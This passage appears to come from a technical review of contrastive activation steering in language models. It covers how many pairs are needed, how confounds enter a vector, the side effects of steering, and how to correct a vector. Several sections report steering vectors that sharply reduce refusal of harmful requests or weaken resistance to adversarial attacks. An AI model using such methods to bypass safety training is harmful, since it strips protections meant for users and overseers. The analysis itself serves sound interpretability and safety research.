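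Even so, pair design can't fully explain the study's results. The same vector can have a large effect on one set of questions and almost none on another, and the difference wasn't due to a lack of room to improve. Before steering, Gemma 3 12B mentioned the cue in 62% of its answers on MMLU and 47% on GPQA, which left more room to improve on GPQA, yet the gain was much larger on MMLU.

Pair design probably matters most when it introduces a strong confound, such as the skewed topics that Xenos and colleagues added on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues compared several reasonable ways to build a vector but no deliberately unbalanced one, so their results don't show that a badly confounded vector would have worked equally well.

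## How many pairs are enough, and what can more pairs not fix?

In many tested cases, about 100 to 150 pairs have been enough for a stable difference of means, and the vector's effect on behavior often levels off with fewer pairs. Adding pairs reduces random error but not confounds.

### Random error shrinks and confounds stay

Suppose a researcher could average over unlimited pairs of one kind, and call the result the full-data vector, v. The activation difference from any single pair is then v plus a deviation peculiar to that pair. Averaging n independent pairs divides the expected squared length of this deviation by n. If the deviations are spread over many dimensions, what remains is nearly perpendicular to v, so

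cosine with the full-data vector ≈ 1/√(1 + k/n)

Here k is the average squared length of a single pair's deviation, divided by the squared length of v. It is small when the pairs agree and large when they don't. If a typical difference is R times as long as v, k is about R² − 1. With the lengths that Braun measured, k is roughly 3 for the datasets that were easiest to steer and more than 15 for the hardest.

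The table uses k = 23, a fairly high value. Its last column uses the earlier invented example, where the vector from unmatched prompts had a cosine of 0.67 with harm because it also contained refusal and crime.

| Pairs | Cosine with the full-data vector | Random error as a share of squared length | Average cosine with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 70% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 19% | 0.60 |
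| 400 | 0.97 | 5% | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0% | 0.67 |

Random error is unrelated to harm, so the last column is 0.67 times the first cosine. That column never exceeds 0.67, however many pairs the researcher adds. A particular small sample might give a higher value by chance, but more pairs of the same kind would bring the value back down.

Matching the two sides on topic raised the limit to 0.76 in the same example. It also made v shorter, which increases k to about 30 if the deviations stay the same size. Even so, 150 topic-matched pairs would give an average cosine with harm of about 0.70, more than any number of unmatched pairs would.

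### How quickly real vectors settle

Braun measured convergence on the 36 multiple-choice datasets described earlier, using Llama 2 7B Chat. For each dataset, he built a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes and compared the vector from each subset with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150.

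These figures are slightly high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. With k = 23, the formula gives cosines of 0.90 and 0.93 with the full-data vector, but Braun's comparison would give 0.92 and 0.95. His results therefore suggest that k was below about 24 for most of the datasets.

Vectors for the datasets that were easier to steer also converged faster, as the formula predicts for pairs that agree. But a stable vector can still steer badly. At 250 pairs, the vectors for the six hardest datasets should have been fairly stable, yet around half the test samples moved the wrong way.

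Fast convergence can be a sign of a confound, such as the refusing answer always being "A". A shift that every pair shares makes v longer without adding variation between pairs, so k falls and the vector converges with fewer pairs.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tested convergence on a much larger scale. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as genuinely pursuing a goal versus exploiting the reward system. They then compared vectors built from separate sets of stories in three models:

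| Stories per side | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | 0.994–0.995 |

Both vectors contain random error here, so the expected cosine is 1/(1 + k/n), the square of the earlier formula. Values of k from about 9 to 13 fit the first two rows well. For the last row, those values give about 0.98, but the measured cosine was higher, perhaps because the two halves of the full set had a more even mix of languages and genres than small random samples do.

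With only eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. Random error in a vector does little harm to detection because it scatters the scores without consistently favoring either side. Steering, however, adds that error to the activations along with the rest of the vector. A high detection score from a few examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction is ready for steering.

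Scherbakov and colleagues also used the vectors to search real chats and web pages. For each side of each contrast, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from a sample of 128,000. A language model judge found a clear example of the intended concept in about half of these texts. Some concepts may be rare in the sample, but a vector can evidently be almost perfectly reproducible and still respond to things other than the intended concept.

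### Why studies give different numbers

A survey by Wehner and colleagues found that most experiments published before September 2024 used between 100 and 1,000 samples, but it gives no general recommendation. Later studies reported diminishing returns at anywhere from about 20 to 160 samples. These studies differed in what they measured and how closely their pairs agreed.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, measured how often steering changed the answers of Llama 3 8B and 70B to multiple-choice questions about personality, politics and safety. Vectors from 160 samples worked almost as well as vectors from five times as many. In a finer test with smaller samples, the results began to converge at around 100 samples, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as about 80.

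The side effects settled much sooner. Hao and colleagues steered with vectors from different numbers of samples, all at strength 2, and measured the change in the models' scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test:

| Samples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger sample averaging out noise and unrelated features. The vector's length probably matters too, because random error makes it longer, by a factor of about √(1 + k/n) for n pairs. With k = 23, a vector from one pair would be almost five times as long as the full-data vector, while one from 89 pairs would be only 12% longer. At the same steering strength, the single-pair vector would push the model much harder, and mostly in a random direction.

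The same effect may help explain a result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), in which Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and public figures. They found that with vectors made from more examples, they could steer more strongly before the quality of the text collapsed. They plot this for a "vegan" persona. If they didn't rescale the vectors to the same length, a given strength steered the model less with the larger datasets. Even at equal length, though, a vector with less random error should damage the text less for the same gain in the trait.

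Bas and Novak also tested whether behaviors with a larger separation between the positive and negative examples were easier to steer, and found almost no correlation (−0.045) across the 50 behaviors. Braun found that separation did predict success, but the two results may not conflict, because Braun divided the distance between the two averages by the spread within each side. A raw distance doesn't account for how much the sides overlap, and it also grows with random error. Bas and Novak saw the distance shrink as they added examples, while steering improved. It is also unclear what they correlated, since they describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another.

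A third estimate comes from *VSPO*, which built a vector for expert versus elementary explanations from pairs of solutions rewritten by Claude. As more pairs were added, the judged expertise of the steered answers rose quickly and then leveled off, at 100 to 150 pairs according to the plot's caption but at 20 to 50 according to the text.

Both readings could describe the same gradual curve. With k = 10, the cosine with the full-data vector would be 0.82 at 20 pairs, 0.91 at 50 and 0.97 at 150. If the effect of steering is roughly proportional to the cosine, going from 50 pairs to 150 would increase it by only about 6%. A low k is plausible here because each pair is two versions of the same solution, and the researchers discarded pairs whose styles didn't differ enough.

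Steering methods that estimate more than an average need more data. *MidSteer* (2026) describes a method that also needs the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their entries vary together. For Llama 2 7B, this matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, while a difference of means has 4,096. Performance stabilized at around 5,000 prompts, and the researchers used 50,000 to be safe. These prompts don't have to be contrast pairs, and the same matrix works for every concept in a model. But an estimate that 100 or 150 pairs are enough for a difference of means clearly doesn't apply to a method like this.

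### When 10,000 pairs count as about 100

The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but the 10,000 pairs in Lee and colleagues' template design reuse 100 requests and 100 openings of each kind.

To allow for this, split k into a part that varies between openings, a part that varies between requests and a part that depends on the combination. The term k/n then becomes

k_openings/(number of openings) + k_requests/(number of requests) + k_combination/(number of pairs)

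where an opening means one refusal and its compliant partner. Suppose the three parts are 15, 5 and 3, which add up to 23. The sum is then 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.0003, or about 0.20. With independent pairs, 115 would give the same error, so 115 is the effective sample size.

| Openings | Requests | Pairs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 115 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 148 |
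| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 354 |

Ten times as many requests barely help in this example, while ten times as many openings triple the effective sample size.

Bas and Novak's main dataset has a similar structure. For each behavior, they asked the same 20 questions under five instructions that encourage it and five that don't, giving 200 examples, or 100 pairs. With the invented figures above, those 100 pairs would be as informative as about seven independent ones, and the cosine with the full-data vector would be about 0.48 instead of 0.90. The real figures could be much better, since the instructions for one behavior may all have similar effects. But adding questions can't reduce the part of the error that comes from having only five instructions on each side.

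In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built vectors for four emotions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Each vector was the average for 800 recordings of an emotion minus the average for neutral recordings. All the recordings came from the same ten speakers. When Kuli built the vectors separately from two groups of five speakers, the cosine between the two "angry" vectors was only 0.65, and between the two "happy" vectors it was 0.60.

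If each group's 400 or so recordings per emotion were independent, k would have to be over 200 to produce such poor agreement. More likely by far, the vectors depend on how a few individuals sound when angry or happy. If so, more recordings of the same people would help little.

The vectors were also barely specific to their emotions. The "angry" vector from one group had a cosine of 0.60 with the "surprise" vector from the other, almost as high as with the other group's "angry" vector. The similarity between emotions was about a third lower across the groups than when all the vectors came from the same ten speakers. Kuli attributes this drop to shared speaker identity, but part of it must come from the smaller groups, which make each vector noisier.

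### Variety of sources

Adding sources can reduce a style confound, which adding pairs from the same sources can't. When the harmful prompts come from one benchmark and the harmless ones from one general collection, the difference in style stays the same size however many prompts the researcher takes from each. If the harmful prompts come from ten benchmarks with unrelated styles, and the harmless ones from ten equally varied collections, the style differences partly average out, as random errors do. The leftover style difference would typically be about a third as long (1/√10) as with one source on each side.

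Using the same sources on both sides is better still, because their styles then cancel completely. Scherbakov and colleagues gave both stories in each pair the same language, genre, setup and generating model. They also built vectors with one language, genre or generating model left out at a time, then tested them on the omitted stories. The median AUROC stayed above 0.99 in every case. However, language models wrote all the stories in much the same way, so the test doesn't show how well the vectors work on stories produced differently.

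A large sample from a single source gives less assurance. Hao and colleagues took their pairs from one collection of multiple-choice questions. The resulting vectors worked on held-out questions from that collection but made no obvious difference to the intended behavior on 540 new questions resembling ordinary user requests. Vectors built from many pairs damaged the text less than vectors built from a single pair, so the larger sample had reduced the noise without making the vectors work in the new setting. The failure may be due as much to the multiple-choice format as to the lack of variety.

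Vectors built from different sources can also point in different directions. In Gemma 3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues compared vectors for the professor cue built from MMLU, from GPQA and from a pool of three question sets, and found cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.91. The pool included the other two sets, which raises its similarity to them, while differences in the chosen layers may have lowered some of the values. Pooling averages what each source contributes, which is useful for a general-purpose vector, but the result may be worse than a specialized vector in any one setting.

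Combining sources reduces only the differences that vary from source to source. If a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in every benchmark, a vector built from a hundred benchmarks will still contain refusal at nearly full weight.

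## What side effects follow from a vector that mixes concepts?

A vector that mixes concepts can change behaviors the researcher meant to leave alone, such as how often the model flatters users or how well it resists attacks on its safety training. Such side effects are common, but researchers have traced very little of the damage to the choice of contrast pairs, because almost no experiment changes only the pairs.

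### Three causes

Suppose a researcher steers towards one behavior and also measures a second. For small shifts, the change in the second behavior is the product of the shift and some vector r, which depends on the later layers. In the additive model, the steering vector is v = d + c·k, where d is the direction of the intended property, k is the direction of a confound, and c is the confound's weight. At steering strength a,

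change in the second behavior ≈ a·(d·r) + a·c·(k·r) + disruption

The first term is an overlap between the two concepts inside the model, which would remain even with perfect contrast pairs. This may be why vectors that raise refusal also raise over-refusal. The second term comes from the pairs and disappears when c is zero. The third comes from steering too strongly, which pushes activations outside their usual range and eventually garbles the text.

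For example, suppose a politeness vector comes from pairs in which the polite replies are also more detailed than the rude ones, and the researcher measures how detailed the steered replies are. If d·r is 0.1, c is 0.5 and k·r is 0.6, steering at strength 1 raises detail by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Balancing the pairs on detail would reduce the side effect to 0.1.

Four tests help to tell the causes apart:

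| Test | Confound in the pairs | Overlap in the model | Too much strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pairs, then adjust the strength to keep the intended effect the same | The side effect shrinks | It stays | It changes little |
| Reverse the vector | The side effect reverses | It reverses | The damage appears in both directions |
| Add a random vector of the same length | Little happens | Little happens | Similar damage appears |
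| Halve the strength | The side effect halves | It halves | It falls by more than half |

Only the first test distinguishes a confound from an overlap. The causes can also combine, because a vector that is mostly a confound needs more strength to produce the intended effect.

### Side effects without broken text

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behavior affects 66 others. The behaviors include thoroughness, initiative, use of analogies and detection of harmful intent. They computed each behavior's steering vector as a difference of means between prompts that express the behavior and prompts that suppress it. About 50 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behavior they were meant to steer in each of three models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

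They added each vector at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts. Another language model rated every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the size of each effect as the slope of the ratings against strength. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, and a few in Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point.

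Excessive strength doesn't explain these results well, which leaves confounds and overlaps as possible explanations. The researchers used only strengths at which the text stayed intact, and most ratings changed roughly in proportion to strength. In a small check, random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. It ranged from short, punchy replies to replies that showed more initiative and gave more examples and explanation. The largest pattern in the same ratings of unsteered replies explained only about 10% of the variation, so the rating questions alone don't produce the steering pattern. Perhaps there is a confound, and the prompts that express many of these behaviors also call for fuller replies. Or the model may have a general control for elaboration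 that many behaviors share. Rebuilding the vectors from pairs matched on level of detail could distinguish these explanations, but the researchers didn't try this.

Some behaviors affected each other in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 4B, the thoroughness vector made the model disclose more uncertainty, but the vector for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This happened in 18% to 26% of the cases where two behaviors significantly affected each other. A confound in one of the two sets of contrast pairs could cause it, for instance if the examples that disclose uncertainty were unusually brief. But the formula also allows it without a confound, because the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction that later layers respond to.

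Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict such cases. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction also poorly predicted its effect on refusal. In three versions of that test on 26 vectors in Gemma 3 4B, the correlations were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24. A vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can therefore still change how often the model refuses.

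### Predicting side effects in advance

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects without steering. From ordinary replies, they learned a map W that estimates a later layer's activation from the activation at the steering layer. They also trained a linear probe r_j for each behavior j, which estimates its rating from the later activation. Their forecast for the effect of vector i on behavior j is

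forecast = (W·v_i)·r_j

This took at most about 2,000 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered replies to measure the effects directly.

The forecasts were better than chance but far from precise. Rank correlations between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Given the measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would have reached only about 0.8 to 0.9. How easily a behavior usually changes, whichever vector the researcher adds, was a better predictor of the size of an effect.

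The forecasts were more accurate about direction. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. According to the paper's appendix, cosine similarity scored 66% to 75% on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance, although the paper describes its method's results as substantially better than simple baselines.

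An accurate forecast wouldn't show what caused a side effect either, because the calculation uses the vector v_i as the researcher built it, including any confound from the pairs.

### Changes across safety behaviors

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, focuses on behaviors related to safety. It compares five steering methods, including a version of Contrastive Activation Addition and two methods that use a difference of means, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers used vectors meant to reduce refusal (as a test of robustness), two kinds of hallucination, or two kinds of social bias, then measured changes on the rest of the 18 datasets.

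They summarize unintended change as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

so improvements count as much as losses. Entanglement was highest for social behaviors, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and for moral and political judgment. It exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. For reasoning it stayed below 2%. The worst individual losses were much larger, at up to 76% for social behaviors. Steering that reduced refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgment by up to 26%.

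Vectors for harmless traits can weaken refusal. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given, the model also began to comply with some harmful requests.

Steering against hallucination also shifted answers to political questions, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Llama's shift may reflect a change in how it phrased its answers rather than in its political leaning, though. An earlier version of the paper left out Llama's political results because the model often gave neither of the answer choices.

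Some of the entanglement probably comes from steering that disrupts the model too much. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter affects the choice of layer as well as strength, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

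Two of the methods reduced unsupported claims in Llama, but the one that used pairs of answer letters increased contradictions of the supplied text, while the other reduced them. The choice of pairs could explain this difference, but so could the way each method computed its vector or the tokens at which it added the vector. The researchers hypothesize that models represent many concepts in overlapping directions.

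### Damage to general ability

Reasoning held up in that benchmark, but other evaluations have found broader damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of 500 concepts, they had a language model write 72 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same instruction. They then measured eleven kinds of side effect, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, fluency, bias and refusal.

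Increasing the steering strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. One of the strongest methods, which adjusts the steering strength at each token, raised concept expression in the 9B model by 1.30 points on a 0-to-2 scale. It also worsened the eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their possible range. No activation steering method expressed the concepts better than a written prompt without causing more side effects.

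Methods that trained a vector usually balanced benefit and damage better than simpler ones such as the difference of means. All the methods learned from the same texts, so the choice of pairs can't explain this gap. A training objective can reward the model for producing a good reply, while a difference of means only describes how two sets of activations differ.

The damage also depends on the prompts that the steered model receives. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B with English prompts and with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, all on scales from 0 to 2:

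| Method and measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means: gain in the concept | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Difference of means: loss of relevance to the instruction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of means: loss of fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Written prompt: gain in the concept | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Written prompt: loss of relevance to the instruction | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Written prompt: loss of fluency | 0.01 | 0.02 |

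The same vectors, applied at the same strength, did more than twice as much damage in the other languages for the same gain. A researcher who tests only on prompts like those used to build the vector could therefore badly underestimate its side effects.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated measures, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. A confound or an overlap explains this pattern better than general disruption, which should lower scores in both directions.

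Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The difference of means kept a relatively large share of its full benefit with only a few examples, while several trained methods needed many more. But the study's measure of benefit combines the concept with relevance and fluency, so it doesn't show how the other nine side effects change with more data.

### A persona that refuses less

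Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, built a vector for a "compliant" persona from system prompts that ask for direct, complete answers and others that ask for evasive ones. Adding the vector lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69% to 32% in Qwen2.5 7B.

They treat persona and refusal as separate directions that interact, because the cosine between the two was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. These values rule out the persona vector being just the refusal direction reversed. But both cosines are well beyond what chance would produce in activations with this many dimensions, and a strong enough vector with a cosine of −0.18 could still push noticeably against refusal.

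The contrast also includes refusal. Several of the evasive system prompts tell the model to refuse or withhold information, and one of the direct ones tells it not to replace answers with refusals. Lower refusal is therefore close to the intended effect of this vector. Testing whether a helpful or direct manner weakens refusal by itself would require leaving refusal out of both sets of instructions.

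Steering strength may also have contributed. Under steering, 56% of Llama's replies to harmful requests neither contained typical refusal wording nor counted as harmful. Zhong and Li call these replies degenerate, meaning typically incoherent or off topic. The category may also include sensible replies that avoid harm without a standard refusal, since 26% of Qwen's unsteered replies fell into it. Every steered reply to 50 ordinary questions was coherent, so the vector hadn't made the model incoherent in general.

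Another test gives better evidence that the persona component caused the drop in refusals. When Zhong and Li removed that component from Llama's activations two layers after adding the vector, refusals returned to 86%, while removing a random direction left them at 2%. Removing the component at the layer where they had added it restored refusals to 97%, but that mostly undoes the steering. Adding a random vector in place of the persona vector would have tested the effect of strength more directly, but they did not do this.

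### Less over-refusal, weaker resistance to attacks

Steering against over-refusal makes side effects especially hard to avoid, because the researcher wants to reduce one kind of refusal and keep another. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), a study from the University of Maryland, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- general specificity, which means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same
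- control specificity, which means that closely related behavior stays the same, here the refusal of harmful requests
- robust specificity, which means that this related behavior also holds up under changed conditions, here adversarial prompts designed to get around the model's safety training

One study tested five steering methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most methods made the models answer more harmless requests that sound harmful. Steering with a difference of means, for example, raised the share of these requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 84% to 92%, and the share that Llama 3.2 3B answered from 68% to 100%.

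General specificity mostly held. Only one trained vector caused a statistically significant loss, cutting Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 62% to 33%. Control specificity also mostly held, and safety on ordinary harmful requests usually changed by only a few points. Robust specificity failed in every model. The difference-of-means vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety score under attack from 0.55 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 means no harmful replies.

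In a two-dimensional plot, the activations of harmful requests with adversarial text lay close to those of harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé suggest that this is why steering makes the model more compliant with both. A simpler explanation may be enough for the Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B was already safe only about half the time under attack, so a modest push towards compliance could change many replies. Its safety score on ordinary harmful requests was 0.97, so it was much further from complying with those.

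The two changes are easier to compare as odds. If the scores are treated as shares of safe replies, the odds of a safe reply fell by a factor of about 2.4 on ordinary harmful requests and 3.3 under attack. In Llama 3.2 3B, the factors were about 2.8 and 3.4. The vector may have weakened refusal by a similar amount in both conditions, even though the score on ordinary harmful requests barely changed. This doesn't explain Gemma 2 2B, where safety improved on ordinary harmful requests but fell under attack.

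### Does changing the pairs change the damage?

Of the evaluations described here, only the over-refusal study comes close to changing just the contrast pairs. The side effects in the others are consistent with confounded pairs but could have other causes. The clearest controlled evidence is still the experiment in which Xenos and colleagues deliberately skewed the topics. It shows that a confound can spoil a vector, but not how much the confound affects other behaviors.

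In the basic version of their difference of means, Goyal and Daumé put compliant replies on the positive side, some to harmless requests that sound harmful and some to ordinary harmless ones. Refusals of the harmless requests that sound harmful went on the negative side. A second version added refusals of truly harmful requests to the positive side, so that steering would preserve them. The table shows the effect on safety under attack:

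| Model | Unsteered score | Change with the basic pairs | Change with harmful refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.60 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The extra examples didn't help, and in Llama 3.2 3B the loss was larger with them. This doesn't show that pair design hardly matters, because the extra examples may have changed the vector only slightly. Suppose, in the additive model, that harm, refusal and alarming wording have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that each group on the positive side is equally large. The basic pairs then give (0, −1, −0.5), and the extended set gives (0.33, −0.67, −0.33). The cosine between these vectors is 0.91, so one would expect similar side effects. The researchers may also have used different layers or strengths for the two versions,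 since they chose these settings by performance on a validation set.

Both versions also contain a confound that would be easy to remove. Ordinary harmless requests appear only on the positive side, so the vector subtracts alarming wording as well as refusal. The wording would cancel if each pair used a single request that sounds harmful, once with a compliant reply and once with a refusal. The vector would still subtract refusal, though, and if the model refuses harmful and harmless requests in the same way, no choice of pairs could reduce one kind of refusal without the other. Joad and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors for the two kinds of refusal, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

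## How can a researcher test and correct what a vector encodes?

A researcher can correct a vector by choosing groups of prompts in which the confound cancels, or by removing the confound after building the vector. Both methods require at least some texts in which the confound and the intended property occur separately. The researcher can then check the vector with tests that a vector for the confound would fail. Classification accuracy isn't enough, because a confound can separate the two sets just as well.

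### Four groups instead of two

The four groups of requests described earlier can separate harm from refusal. Call their average activations HR (harmful and refused), HA (harmful and answered), BR (benign and refused) and BA (benign and answered). Then

v_harm = ½·[(HR − BR) + (HA − BA)]

v_refusal = ½·[(HR − HA) + (BR − BA)]

The first formula compares harmful requests only with benign ones that got the same response. The second compares refused requests only with answered ones in the same category, harmful or benign.

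Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal. HR is then (1, 1), HA is (1, 0), BR is (0, 1) and BA is (0, 0). The harm vector is ½·[(1, 0) + (1, 0)] = (1, 0), and the refusal vector is ½·[(0, 1) + (0, 1)] = (0, 1). Subtracting BA from HR, as most prompt contrasts roughly do, would give (1, 1).

Each group has to count equally, however many prompts it contains. If the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the benign ones, contrasting all the harmful requests with all the benign ones gives (1, 0.9), or 1 part harmfulness to 0.9 parts refusal, which is almost the same mixture as before.

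Two of the groups are rare, which limits precision. With 500 requests in each common group and 12 in each rare one, both vectors have about as much random error as they would with 23 requests in every group.

Writing prompts to fill the rare groups is hard. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar design, which sorts hidden instructions into four groups by whether they are harmful and whether they suit the persona the model is playing. The researchers had to write the instructions for two of the groups themselves. Independent judges gave the harmful instructions that suited the persona a harm rating of only 22.7, compared with 72.1 for the harmful ones that didn't.

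Harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, too, and benign requests that it refuses often contain alarming words. The table adds both problems to the example, with invented numbers:

| Group or vector | Ideal (harm, refusal) | More realistic (harm, refusal, alarming words) |
|---|---|---|
| HR | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| HA | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0.2) |
| BR | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.8) |
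| BA | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| Harm vector | (1, 0) | (0.65, 0, −0.1) |
| Refusal vector | (0, 1) | (0.35, 1, 0.5) |

The harm vector still doesn't encode refusal, but the refusal vector now encodes some harm and a good deal of alarming wording. Adding more requests of the same kinds wouldn't change this. The researcher would have to match the refused and answered requests on severity and wording.

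Kwon and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their refusal vector corresponds to HR − HA. In this example it would be (0.7, 1, 0.3). Its component for alarming wording is smaller than the four-group vector's, but its component for harm is twice as large.

### Subtracting a nuisance direction

If better prompts aren't available, a researcher can estimate the confound's direction separately and subtract it. For a nuisance direction u of length 1,

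v' = v − (v·u)·u

Xenos and colleagues used this formula to repair the vector they had built from skewed topics. If there are several nuisance directions, the researcher should first make them perpendicular to each other, as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does. Otherwise, the formula would subtract any overlap between them more than once.

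Researchers can sometimes estimate the nuisance direction without labels. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated question content from activations on the questions alone, then removed it from vectors for reasoning behavior. This would be risky for refusal, because a request's content includes its harmfulness and much of what leads the model to refuse.

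Subtraction causes trouble when the target and the nuisance overlap. Let t and n be their directions, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.9, and let v = t + 0.7·n. The formula gives

v' = t − 0.9·n

This vector is perpendicular to n, but its length is only 0.44, so restoring it to length 1 would magnify any random error by a factor of 2.3. It also steers against the nuisance. If t were refusal and n were harm, adding v' would push the model to refuse while making the request seem less harmful. If the cosine between t and n were 0.4, the length would be 0.92 and the unwanted term only −0.4·n.

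A researcher can also subtract only part of the overlap. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) did this when separating a vector for over-refusal from one for justified refusal. Subtracting all of the overlap left the model overly cautious about ambiguous requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head. Multiplying the subtracted part by a smaller coefficient reduced that caution but left the two kinds of refusal less separate.

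Subtraction has had mixed results. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removed a component that disturbed the model's attention, and the remaining vector kept 88% of the intended gain and caused only 21% of the original loss in general usefulness. But *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that removing one component from vectors built from answers consistently weakened them, because that component had produced much of the steering effect.

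A side effect can also remain after the subtraction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the direction for an untargeted behavior from a steering vector. The edited vector still produced the target behavior, but it could still produce the untargeted one too. Later layers may link two behaviors even when their vectors are perpendicular.

For the same reason, a researcher can't determine what share of the effect each part of a vector causes by testing the parts separately. In *Don't Lose Focus*, the two parts improved the target test score by 7.4 and 1.7 points when used alone, a total of 9.1, while the full vector improved it by 8.4.

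### Erasing the concept from the activations

Concept erasure edits the activations before the researcher computes the vector. *LEACE* (2023) gives the smallest edit that leaves a label uncorrelated with every number in the activation, so that a linear classifier can't recover it. When the label z of each text is known, the edited activation is

x' = x − Σ_xz·Σ_zz⁻¹·(z − average z)

where Σ_xz is the covariance between the activation and the label, and Σ_zz is the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, Σ_xz·Σ_zz⁻¹ is just the difference of means between texts with the label and texts without it. Erasing "about crime" therefore gives crime texts and other texts the same average activation.

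This can remove part of the target too. In the earlier invented example, 80% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones were about crime. If the two sets are equally large, 89% of the crime prompts are harmful, compared with 18% of the others. Leaving refusal aside, the difference of means for crime is therefore d_crime + 0.71·d_harm. Erasing it changes the steering vector to

d_harm + 0.7·d_crime − 0.7·(d_crime + 0.71·d_harm) ≈ 0.5·d_harm

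Removing the crime term this way also removes half of the harm term. If all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones were about crime, it would remove the whole vector. The researcher could avoid this loss by estimating the crime direction separately within the harmful prompts and within the harmless prompts, which is the same four-group design.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) offers another remedy, an edit that removes the unwanted label but preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen target. When the label and target were highly correlated, it tended to preserve accuracy on the target task better than earlier methods. However, no edit can do both if the activations' covariances with the label and the target lie along the same line, a limit that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also describes. These guarantees cover only linear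 classifiers, so the model's nonlinear later layers might still recover the erased label.

### Filtering with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder lets a researcher keep or discard parts of an activation without first measuring a nuisance direction. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to clean up vectors built from multiple-choice pairs.

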